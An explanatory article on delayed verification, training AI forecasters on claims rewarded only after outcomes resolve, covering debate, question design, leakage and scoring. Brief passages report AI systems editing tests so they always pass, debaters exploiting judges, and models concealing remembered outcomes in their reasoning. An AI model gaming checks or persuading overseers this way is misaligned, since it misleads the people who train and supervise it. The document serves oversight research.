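# Delayed verification: training AI on claims that can only be checked later

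## What delayed verification is and when it is needed

Delayed verification is a way of training AI models on claims that nobody can check when the model makes them. The model states, for example, how likely an event is. Its trainer stores the statement, waits until the outcome is known, and then rewards or penalises the model. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Most of the work on it so far concerns forecasting, in which language models assign probabilities to outcomes in elections, prices, court rulings and the weather. It is also relevant to what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of giving a useful training signal to a system whose work its supervisors cannot check. Supervisors may be unable to check the work because it is too long or too technical, or because the fact that would settle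 the matter does not exist yet. Delayed verification is useful in the second case.

### How reward trains a model

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers call this pattern of probabilities the model's policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The trainer gives the model a prompt and lets it answer several times. Each attempt, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer, is called a rollout. A person or a program gives each rollout a number, called the reward. In a step called the update, an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The updated model gets a new batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

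One widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares a model's rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version of GRPO, the update makes the right rollout more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all four had been right, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

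The reward usually comes from human preferences or an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer and scores the rollouts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes automatic checks such as unit tests, which run code to see whether it does its job, and an exact match with the known answer to a maths problem. Both kinds of reward arrive almost immediately, and the usual training programs depend on that speed. Each update starts from the model that the last one produced, so a reward that takes a month to arrive delays every later update.

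Automatic checks and judges both have faults. Automatic checks work for maths and coding tasks that are easy to verify, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out, but not for tasks that are hard to verify. A model may also get round a check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions AI systems that edit the tests so that they always pass, instead of solving the problem. Judges can fail when trainers don't have the true answer. In *Debate update*, a report on their experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano warn that almost any incentive trainers set up in that situation is likely to favour what sounds plausible to the human supervisors over what the model believes.

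### Debate and the claims it leaves over

Debate is a well-known proposal for helping the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the hope that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

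"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them makes a statement that the judge can assess correctly. The full case for Bali or Alaska is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters are strong, that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

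Task decomposition is a similar idea, in which people or models break a hard question into easier subquestions and then combine the answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, combines decomposition with debate. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI must search the literature, throw out studies with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Checking all of this by hand would take a great deal of work. In the debate version, one AI writes out every step, a second AI points to the one step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step.

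This works because the person can open the disputed study and look, and experiments on debate have usually given the judge similar evidence. Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about them. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9% after a debate, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes experiments in which human judges who had not read a short story heard debaters argue about it, and the debaters could show them certified quotations. Judges did better with these debates than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues explicitly note a limit of debate, which is that two debaters cannot usefully argue about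 a coin flip "if the coin is never revealed".

In a hypothetical example, a company is testing a new drug, and the claim is that the trial will meet its primary endpoint by 30 June 2028. The primary endpoint is the main result, chosen before the trial begins, that determines whether the trial counts as a success. One debater puts the probability at 80% and the other at 30%. The first points to a strong effect in an earlier, smaller trial. The second answers that small trials tend to exaggerate effects and that several similar drugs have failed. The judge can have all of this checked, because the report of the earlier trial exists and somebody can count the failures.

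Debaters who agree on every document may still be 50 points apart, because they disagree about how far the small trial's result will apply to the patients in the large one, and no document contains the answer. The judge then has two numbers and no way to check either. Irving and colleagues foresaw arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, but acknowledged that only experiments could show whether people can judge such debates.

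Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something by step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by generalising from data. Debate is a tool for verifying the first kind of knowledge, so it may not work well for forecasts. A forecaster that has learned from the histories of thousands of trials may have good grounds for saying 80% but be unable to set them out as steps a layperson could follow.

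If the trainer rewards whichever debater the judge prefers anyway, the model learns in part to win over the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports results favourable to debate overall, yet its authors think that debaters learn to exploit the judge by default unless the trainer restricts them. The effect of debate also depends on the judge. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85% to 90% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from about 85% to 79%, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers could see this difference because they had the right answers, which nobody has for the drug trial.

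### Three kinds of empirical claim

But somebody will have the answer to the trial in 2028, which is not true of many other questions that are hard to judge. It helps to sort empirical claims by what would settle them.

People can check some claims now if they pay for it, such as whether the earlier drug trial had a clear flaw, or anything a laboratory could test this week. Delaying verification helps little with these claims. The trainer should pay to check them all, or a random sample if checking them all is too expensive. Other claims can't be checked until some event happens, after which a stated rule and source will settle them as true or false. Still others will never be settled, because the evidence is gone, because they concern what would have happened in other circumstances, or because no observation would count as deciding them.

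The trial result is at first a claim that later events will settle. Once the last patient has been measured and the company's statisticians open the data, the company can look up the result, while everyone else still has to wait for the announcement. How a claim is classified therefore depends on the date and on who wants to check it.

It is harder to classify a claim about what caused a past war, such as the claim that Russia's general mobilisation in July 1914 caused the First World War. Some parts can be checked now, such as the hour of the order and what ministers in Berlin had heard by then. Other parts might be settled later if an unknown diary turns up, but a trainer cannot plan around that. The core of the claim is that without the mobilisation there would have been no war, or a different one. That cannot be settled, however many documents historians agree on, because nobody can rerun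 that July without the mobilisation.

The value of a research agenda is probably the most awkward of the three to check. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, separates work that people can test by experiment or formal methods from conceptual research, where they think and argue but never "get to see the answer". He adds that some conceptual research becomes testable later. For instance, ideas about deceptive AI systems were once purely theoretical, and researchers can now run experiments on some of them. An agenda therefore contains some claims that events will settle, such as whether a proposed method will detect hidden flaws in next year's models. It also contains the claim that the same people could not have done more good with their time, which is as hard to check as a claim about the war that did not happen. A forecast that the agenda's papers will have 500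 citations by 2029 is a tempting substitute because it will resolve, but it is a different claim from one about the agenda's value.

Large questions rarely fall into a single class. Debate and decomposition can break them into pieces, and delayed verification is for the pieces that can't be checked until some event happens.

### The five steps

Delayed verification means withholding the reward for a claim until someone has observed the outcome that settles it. The procedure is a loop that would run as follows for the drug trial.

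1. Record. The model produces several rollouts, each ending in a probability. The trainer stores them with the date, the exact wording of the claim, and the rule and source that will settle it.
2. Wait. The time between the claim and its settlement is the horizon. Training on other claims can continue meanwhile.
3. Resolve. When the company publishes its result, a resolver (a person, a program or another model) applies the rule and marks the claim true or false.
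4. Score. A success does not prove that 80% was the right number, since events with a 30% chance also happen, so the trainer computes each reward with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest probabilities earn the most on average.
5. Update. The algorithm takes the stored rollouts, now with their rewards attached, and adjusts the model.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a working version with a horizon of one day. At eight each evening, their system collects questions whose answers should be known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and keeps 500 of them. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once before it answers. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. The researchers trained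 three small open models this way for eight days. They then gave the original and all eight daily versions of each model the same 500 questions on a single day. Accuracy, probability scores and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur) generally improved with each day of training. This is decent evidence that the system works and that models can learn from its reward. It provides little evidence about horizons of a year or more, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

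Delayed verification is attractive because the reward does not depend on persuading anyone. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Future-as-Label* that a model judging a forecast when it is made has the same evidence as the forecaster and can pass on its own biases, whereas the outcome provides evidence that neither had. They determine outcomes with a language model that reads later news and never sees the forecasts, so arguments in a forecast cannot influence it. It can still misread the news, which makes the reward noisier. Process supervision, in which an overseer rewards reasoning before the outcome is known, is faster but lacks this protection.

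Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions, with rewards based only on outcomes. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. They used replay, which means training on events that had already happened but that the model did not know about, so nobody had to wait for the answers.

For claims like the drug trial, four difficulties remain:

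- Some claims never settle, or settle late: on average Han and colleagues could not retrieve an answer on schedule for 35.65% of their questions, even at a horizon of one day, and they discarded those questions.
- Credit is hard to assign over a long delay, a problem that Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, date back to Minsky's work in 1961, and their tests of leading models in a simulated wholesale business show that the models themselves still often fail to act on the delayed effects of their own decisions.
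- A forecast can influence what it predicts, whereas Turtel and colleagues assume outcomes that are independent of the model, and a published figure of 30% might lead investors to abandon the drug before the trial ends.
- The method is slow, since a forecast from December 2026 would earn its reward almost nineteen months later, and Carlsmith notes that training on such distant results costs calendar time and leaves the trainer with few data points.

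## Collecting claims that will resolve

People rarely state claims precisely enough to check later. Someone who says a new drug works hasn't said for whom, by what measure or by when. A trainer has to rewrite this as a claim that a stranger could mark true or false on a known date, and then find thousands of other claims and their outcomes.

### A rule for the drug trial

"The trial will meet its primary endpoint by 30 June 2028" is far better than "the drug works", but it still has holes. The company might measure its last patient in May 2028 and announce the result in August. It might stop the trial early because the drug is clearly working, or because it clearly isn't. It might change the endpoint halfway through. The trainer should settle these cases before the model makes its forecast, because anyone who settles them afterwards may lean towards the answer they expected. A full rule could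 look like this (the trial and all its details are invented):

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The company reports that the trial met the primary endpoint listed in the public trial registry on 5 December 2026, at the significance level in the trial's protocol. |
| Dates | The report appears between 5 December 2026 and 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2028. |
| Source | The company's press release or stock-exchange filing. If they disagree, the filing counts. |
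| Edge cases | True if the company stops the trial early for success on that endpoint. False if it stops the trial for harm or lack of effect, if the trial meets only one of two primary endpoints, or if the company has reported nothing by the deadline. |
| Void | The trial never enrols a patient, or the company changes the endpoint and reports no result for the original one. |

Most of these parts correspond to instructions that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave their question-writing AI agents in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The agents must define every term and give a start date, a deadline and a time zone. They must also be sure that a source will exist when the question resolves, which rules out a one-off consultancy report that may never appear. Where a term is hard to define, Bosse and colleagues suggest a narrower substitute.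 For example, "war between China and Taiwan" could be replaced with either side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours.

If a claim resolves to no when nothing has been reported by the deadline, the model has to forecast whether the company will report on time as well as whether the drug will succeed. Suppose it gives the drug a 75% chance of success and the company an 80% chance of reporting on time (both numbers are invented). If the two are independent, its forecast should be 60%. Deadlines can easily dominate such forecasts. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a big institution has announced a plan, questions about whether it will carry it out within three months almost always resolve to no. A model that trains on many claims with tight deadlines may learn more about delays than about whether drugs work. To avoid this, the trainer can set the deadline well after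 the expected date, or ask separately whether the result will appear on time and whether, if it appears, it will be positive.

The resolver also needs a rule for when to void a question. *CruxBench* (2026) instructs an AI resolver to return a question as unresolvable rather than guess in cases such as missing data, ambiguous criteria, conflicting evidence, or evidence that is only indirect. Voiding should stay rare and follow the written rule, since a trainer who voided every abandoned trial would discard mostly failures.

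Careful wording doesn't prevent every dispute. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a contract about US forces entering Iran. It was traded on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events and the price serves as a probability. After an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E, traders agreed that the rescue didn't count, and the price fell almost to zero. The market's dispute system then ruled that it did. The traders knew what had happened in Iran and were wrong only about the rule, so a model trained on this outcome would have learned little about Iran.

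Such questions may be hard to screen out in advance. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models could not predict from the text of the rules which questions on the prediction market Polymarket would end in dispute. Disputes seem to arise when something happens that the rule's author didn't think of. The table probably omits some of the drug trial's edge cases for the same reason.

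### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The company's scientists probably have an explanation as well as a prediction. They might think that the drug calms an overactive immune response and that this slows the disease. The claim about the endpoint includes only the last step. If the trial succeeds, a model that assigned 80% gets the same reward whether it based its forecast on the mechanism, the record of similar drugs, or a guess. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) makes this objection to outcome rewards in general, since they can reward lucky guesses and penalize well-supported forecasts. The claim also omits the size of the effect, so it resolves as true whether the drug just passes the statistical threshold or halves the number of deaths.

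A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to each claim in a group, but such claims come true 70% of the time. By the usual formula for sampling error, the trainer needs about 84 independent claims for the ten-point gap to equal two standard errors. Nobody can run the drug trial 84 times, so the trainer needs many different claims.

Writing several claims from one explanation recovers some of the loss. If the immune explanation is right, a blood marker of inflammation should fall within the first few weeks, and patients who start with the most inflammation should benefit most. The trial's published report could settle both claims. Bosse and colleagues used a similar method to aid forecasting. For each of 500 questions, one agent wrote three to five narrower questions, a model forecast those, and the final forecaster saw the results.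 The final forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The improvement is modest, but it suggests the narrower questions contain useful information. Narrower claims still can't fully test an explanation, because a rival explanation may predict the same results.

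Agents can now write claims in bulk, though most of their drafts are poor. Bosse and colleagues had agents draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mainly news articles. Other agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, and a last step removed duplicates, leaving 1,499. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these, rejecting 12 as ambiguous or flawed and calling another 25 trivial. Once the trainer has enough claims, they can wait for the outcomes (live training) or use events that have already happened (replay).

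### Waiting for outcomes: FutureWorld

Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system, which has a one-day horizon, collects material about coming events from 72 websites and uses fixed rules and templates to turn it into yes-or-no questions. A language model then removes questions that public evidence could not settle, that are trivial, or that would be unsafe to publish. About 2,047 questions a day remain.

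The system cuts these questions to 500. It sorts them by subject and gives each subject as equal a share as it can. Within a subject, it groups questions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Without this step, a day's batch might be mostly near-identical questions, and the model would be trained on the same thing repeatedly.

For each of the model's four attempts at a question, the system stores the question, the time, each search and its results, and the final probability, and leaves the outcome and reward blank. It fetches the outcomes the following evening, using a separate program for each source because a weather site and a price database publish results in different formats. It drops any question for which it finds no reliable answer.

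The reward is the negative Brier score. A forecast of 80% receives a reward of −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, and an attempt that ends without a valid probability receives −1. The system adds the reward to the stored record and runs the GRPO update. The update applies to the model's reasoning and searches but not to the search results, which the model didn't write.

The three models had roughly three, four and eight billion parameters, and all the work ran on two graphics processors. Each model trained on at most 4,000 questions over eight days. The final versions improved on the originals overall in accuracy, Brier score and calibration, and beat them in most subject areas. Han and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice and numerical questions that they had not seen in training. All three trained models outscored their untrained versions over five consecutive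 days, and some at times beat GPT-5.4 with web search. This is a good sign that the models learned more than how to answer one type of question.

The design's main advantage is that the models could not look up the answers, because nobody knew them when the models made their forecasts. But the models could look up other people's forecasts, because Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) found that models with access to the market price all ended up with forecasts close to it. Some of FutureWorld's gains may therefore come from learning to find and copy good forecasts. Copying works for questions that many people bet on, but would be little help with an obscure drug trial.

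### Replaying the past

In replay, the outcome is already on record, so the trainer has to keep it from the model. Turtel and colleagues do this for their Future-as-Label dataset with an information mask, a knowledge cutoff and a separate resolver.

Turtel and colleagues begin by freezing a collection of English-language news at some past date. Their system uses only those articles to generate a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve later. They show the model in training nothing published after the freeze, a restriction called the information mask. Since the mask depends on dates, they leave out articles whose timestamps are missing or ambiguous.

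The mask controls which text the model receives during the exercise, but the model's original training text may already include the outcome. Turtel and colleagues therefore use only events that resolved after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which that training text ends.

The resolver, which reads the later news, is Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its parameters are also frozen during training. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver cannot resolve with high confidence. They date each outcome by the earliest source that supports it.

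The dataset has 5,120 training questions and 500 test questions. The training forecasts are dated from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and the test forecasts start on 1 February 2025. The questions resolve from days to several weeks after the forecast date. All the outcomes were available before training began, so there was no wait for questions to resolve.

In this design the model gets a fixed set of articles, whereas real forecasters have to search for information. Newer systems include that search. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 18.8 million dated news articles and 1,568 past events from Polymarket. A model revisits each event on several dates before it closes, and can search only articles dated up to that day. Afifi and colleagues let the model search the real web through a set of filters. Giving the model more freedom to search makes the exercise more realistic,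 but it also makes it harder to mask later information.

### Leaks through search

Leakage is any route by which information from after the forast date reaches the model during replay. It inflates test scores, and in training it also changes what the model learns. If one of four rollouts comes across the answer, that rollout will probably earn the highest reward, and the update will reinforce whatever led to the answer. The model then gets better at finding existing answers, which doesn't help with questions that have no answer yet.

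Telling a search engine to return only pages from before a certain date does not reliably keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 past questions from Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for later information. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of questions with Google's date filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

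The pages leaked in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. An article from 2016 had no later information in its text, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak by leaving something out. For a question about whether there would be a US–Iran war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

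El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages. On 93 questions, its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. They had chosen questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so this difference applies only to questions with a leak. It is still larger than most gains researchers report from training.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a subtler problem. Even if every page is old, today's search engine can rank the pages using knowledge of later events. They searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which few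 people abroad had heard of before the pandemic. Filtering the pages by content wouldn't catch this, since the pages themselves may contain no later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word matching or a search model from before the forecast date, and accept that the results may be worse.

For the more obvious leaks, some researchers ask a language model to read each search result and remove anything that seems to come from a later date. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the same 61 past questions with and without such a filter. Scores were 25 to 37 points lower, out of 100, with the filter. Removing leaks may not explain the whole drop. The filter is given the right answer and removes pages that strongly hint at it, so it can also remove good evidence that was available at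 the time.

Filters of this kind generally discard clean results along with leaking ones. The one in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) caught 320 of 341 leaking results but also removed 577 clean ones, or 29.9% of all clean results. An example from Afifi and colleagues shows how this can affect a forecast. Their model had to estimate, as of 11 June 2026, the probability that President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open, and the model ended up using an article about the 2024 election campaign. It gave a probability of 20%. The meeting didn't happen, so the forecast still received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

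A frozen archive is safer. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly snapshots of Reddit, which nobody can edit afterwards, and its database returns only posts written before the forecast date. With news archives, the trainer has to decide which date to trust. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses the day a crawler saved each article, because the articles' stated dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. This is more cautious, since a saved copy cannot contain anything written after it was saved. Archives have limited coverage, however. In *Hindcast*, access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models, but mainly on events that Reddit users had discussed in advance.

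### Leaks through the model's memory

The outcome may also already be in the model's training data. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023. It reported no meeting, consistent with its official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Still, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, as Afifi and colleagues do, using only events from after the model's release.

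Telling a model to forget older events only partly works, though it would be far more convenient than waiting for new claims to resolve. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They then compared each model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after it. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference. In more than 98% of cases, the models' written reasoning didn't mention later events, so a trainer who checks the reasoning for leakage will miss much of it.

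The remaining 52% may not all be leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that a model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, and so should forecast them better. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where memory could not help. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. They prove that scores alone can never separate this effect from leakage, however many questions are used. This makes the 52% a less reliable measure of leakage, but it gives no reason to think that models can ignore what they know when asked to.

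Zhang and Stadie also derive how much a partial memory is worth. Suppose that the model would honestly forecast *h*, that the outcome is *y* (1 or 0), and that a memory pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

The remaining error is *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*), so the Brier score falls from (*h* − *y*)² to (1 − *w*)²(*h* − *y*)². The saving is

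(*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*).

In an invented example, the honest forecast for a drug trial is 40% and the trial succeeds, giving a Brier score of 0.36. A vague memory of the result that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes, where the honest error is large, provided the training text covered them well enough for the model to learn them.

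Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of one model on the same news-style documents about 988 past questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. That copy scored better the more often an outcome appeared. Its advantage over the other copy reached 0.063 at 64 appearances and was about zero for questions whose outcomes never appeared. The formula predicted the pattern fairly well but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

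To measure leakage in a commercial model, researchers need something to compare it with. They can compare its performance before and after its own cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around that date while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly. They can also use a similar model known not to have seen the outcomes. If the comparison estimates how much leakage lowered the error across the whole test, the researcher adds that amount back. For example, a Brier score of 0.15 with an estimated leakage effect of 0.03 becomes 0.18 (these numbers are invented). With the cutoff method, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. The simple before-and-after check also suggested leakage in five other models. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in those models at the dates they tested, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

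An adjusted average is useful for judging a model after training. It doesn't correct individual rewards during training, because it doesn't identify the rollouts in which the model remembered something. The trainer still has to pick clean claims at the start.

Training on one question can also reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries that preceded it. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model has always trained on events up to shortly before the forecast, so it practises only short horizons.

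Outcomes can leak from training into testing in a similar way. Turtel and colleagues split their data by forecast date, but a forecast made in late January 2025 could resolve weeks later. The training data may therefore include some February outcomes, even though the test period starts on 1 February. The effect is probably small. Ye and colleagues avoid it in Forecast-Dojo by requiring every training event to close before March 2026 and every test event to open after that.

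### Leaks through the choice of questions

The list of questions can reveal answers even if the archive is perfect and the model remembers nothing. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 replays the question because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to no, and its presence on the list reveals that answer.

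Paleka and colleagues found this in published datasets. A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues includes questions such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of its questions have this flaw, as do at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET. Even small shares can matter in training, because rewards can teach a model to answer yes to questions with distant deadlines without the model detecting that it is in a replay.

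The remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the trainer built the dataset. Suppose a trainer is building a replay set in March 2028, and one question is whether the drug company will report its result by 30 June 2028. If the company has already reported, the answer is yes, but a no could not have been confirmed before July, so the trainer has to leave the question out until then.

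Questions that agents write from the news have a related fault, because news mostly reports things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in the same dataset are this specific, though they admit that the judgement is subjective. The dataset also includes altered questions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

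Writing questions from later news also leaves out some events. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so agents using this method will rarely ask about its third-quarter revenue, even though a forecaster in 2024 might well have wanted to predict it.

*Curating the Future* used language models to write questions from 250,000 news articles. Training on the raw questions made the forecasting model worse, because their wording contained shortcuts to the answers. Filtering and rewriting left about 52,000 questions, which did improve the model. *AlphaBet* (2026) follows a similar recipe for one of its training sets, with at most one question per article, and gives the model only evidence from more than 30 days before the recorded outcome. Turtel and colleagues avoid the worst of these shortcuts by writing each question from articles published before the event.

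Filters can reintroduce hindsight into a dataset. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues remove events whose eventual outcome the market had already priced as nearly certain. As described, this rule keeps events where the market had priced the wrong outcome as nearly certain, so a model trained on the remaining events could learn to overestimate how often upsets happen. Afifi and colleagues keep only questions whose market price was between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which removes easy questions without using the outcome.

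### When the resolver is wrong

Delayed verification assumes that somebody marks the outcomes correctly. Marking them is easier than forecasting them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compares the task to fact-checking, since the event is over and the resolver only has to find the evidence and apply the rule.

The best figures on error rates come from Bosse and colleagues. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved each of the 1,499 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further verdict on the 131 where they disagreed. An expert then resolved a random 100 by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found that the system had made four mistakes. It had marked one false claim true and one true claim false, and had answered two questions that it should have voided. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate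 an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for an earlier system.

Random errors of this size do limited harm. If a resolver flips a fraction *e* of outcomes at random, it will mark a claim with true probability *p* as true with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. At an error rate of 5%, a claim with a 60% chance is marked true 59% of the time, a negligible change. A claim with a 99% chance is marked true about 94% of the time, so a model does best in training by predicting 94%, and it learns to avoid extreme probabilities even when they are right.

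Real errors cluster in certain kinds of questions. AI resolvers struggle with websites that require filling in a form, with long PDF files, and above all with showing that something obscure did not happen. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the answer wrong because they found no news of it, which is weak evidence about what a database contains. If resolvers repeatedly mark events that get little news coverage as not having happened, the model will learn to give such events low probabilities, and more data won't correct this.

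The choice of resolver also matters. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have voided any questions. When another question depended on what a web page had shown during a certain period, they looked at the current page, while Opus 4.5 either found archived copies or recognised that it could not check. In the drug trial, the resolver might find a press release that reports an "encouraging trend" without plainly stating that the trial missed its endpoint. Adding a second resolver, or having a person check the disputed cases, is a small burden compared with waiting nineteen months.

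### Replay or waiting

Replay gives the trainer thousands of rewards at once and lets researchers repeat an experiment under the same conditions. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues call live questions impractical for training. FutureWorld does train on live questions, but only with a one-day horizon. Chai and colleagues report that scores in their filtered replay correlate strongly with scores on a live leaderboard. This supports using replay to compare forecasting systems, but it is weaker support for using replay in training, which rewards the model for exploiting whatever the filters missed.

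Replay's second limit, which better filters cannot remove, is that clean events have to fall between the model's cutoff, or preferably its release, and today. For a model released in June 2026, that window was about six months long by December, too short for any claim with a nineteen-month horizon. To replay claims like the one about the drug trial, the trainer would need a model from around May 2025 or earlier, which is old by the standards of the field. The supply also expires, because a question that is clean for this year's models will be in the training data of next year's, as Ye and colleagues note in *Hindcast*.

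Waiting for claims to resolve avoids any leak of the outcome and works with the newest model, but it delays training. Trainers therefore tend to favour claims that resolve soon. A trainer who wants to update a model the next day will ask about temperatures and prices, as FutureWorld does.

A trainer can collect unresolved claims while training the model on resolved ones. The trainer can record the forecast about the drug trial now, under a fixed rule, and leave it until the company reports. Meanwhile, the same model can practise on trials whose results have come out since its release, even if those forecasts look only a few months ahead. The recorded forecast will later provide a check that no leak could have influenced.

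## Scoring forecasts once outcomes are known

Suppose the drug company reports a success on time, and the trainer has to assign rewards to two rollouts, one that forecast a 90% chance of success and one that forecast 70%. The simplest formula subtracts the forecast's distance from the outcome, so a 70% forecast loses 0.3 points after a success and 0.7 after a failure. This trains the model to exaggerate. If the true chance of success is 70%, a forecast of 70% loses 0.42 points on average, while a forecast of 100% loses only 0.30.

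### The Brier and log scores

Proper scoring rules don't have this flaw, and trainers mostly use two of them. If *p* is the forecast and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), the rewards are:

- Brier: −(*p* − *y*)²
- Log: ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Suppose the event has a true chance *q*. The average Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

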